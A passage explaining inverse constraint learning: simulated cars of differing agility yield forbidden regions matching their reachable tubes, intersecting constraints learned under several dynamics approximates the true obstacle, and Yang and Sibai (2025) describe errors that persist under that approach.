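The paper tests this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. One could change its speed and direction much faster than the other. From about 200 demonstrations per car, the learner inferred a larger forbidden area for the less agile car, and each area roughly matched that car's computed tube. For a car agile enough to stop or turn at once, the tube is just the obstacle. A forbidden area learned from a less agile car therefore makes a more agile one too cautious, while one learned from a perfectly agile car is safe to use with any car that plans ahead.

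This affects the choice of a second environment. If the observer changes only the rewards, the states the expert has to avoid stay the same, so any change of route is a response to the new rewards. If the observer changes the dynamics, the expert may enter a state it used to avoid because the state is no longer dangerous, even though it hasn't given up any rule. The paper suggests learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should approximate the real obstacle.

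Some errors would remain. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build on the same result and assume that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. They point out that if the expert departs from the controller for some other reason, the learner will mark the skipped states as forbidden. If the expert departs in the same way under every dynamics, those states will stay in the intersection.
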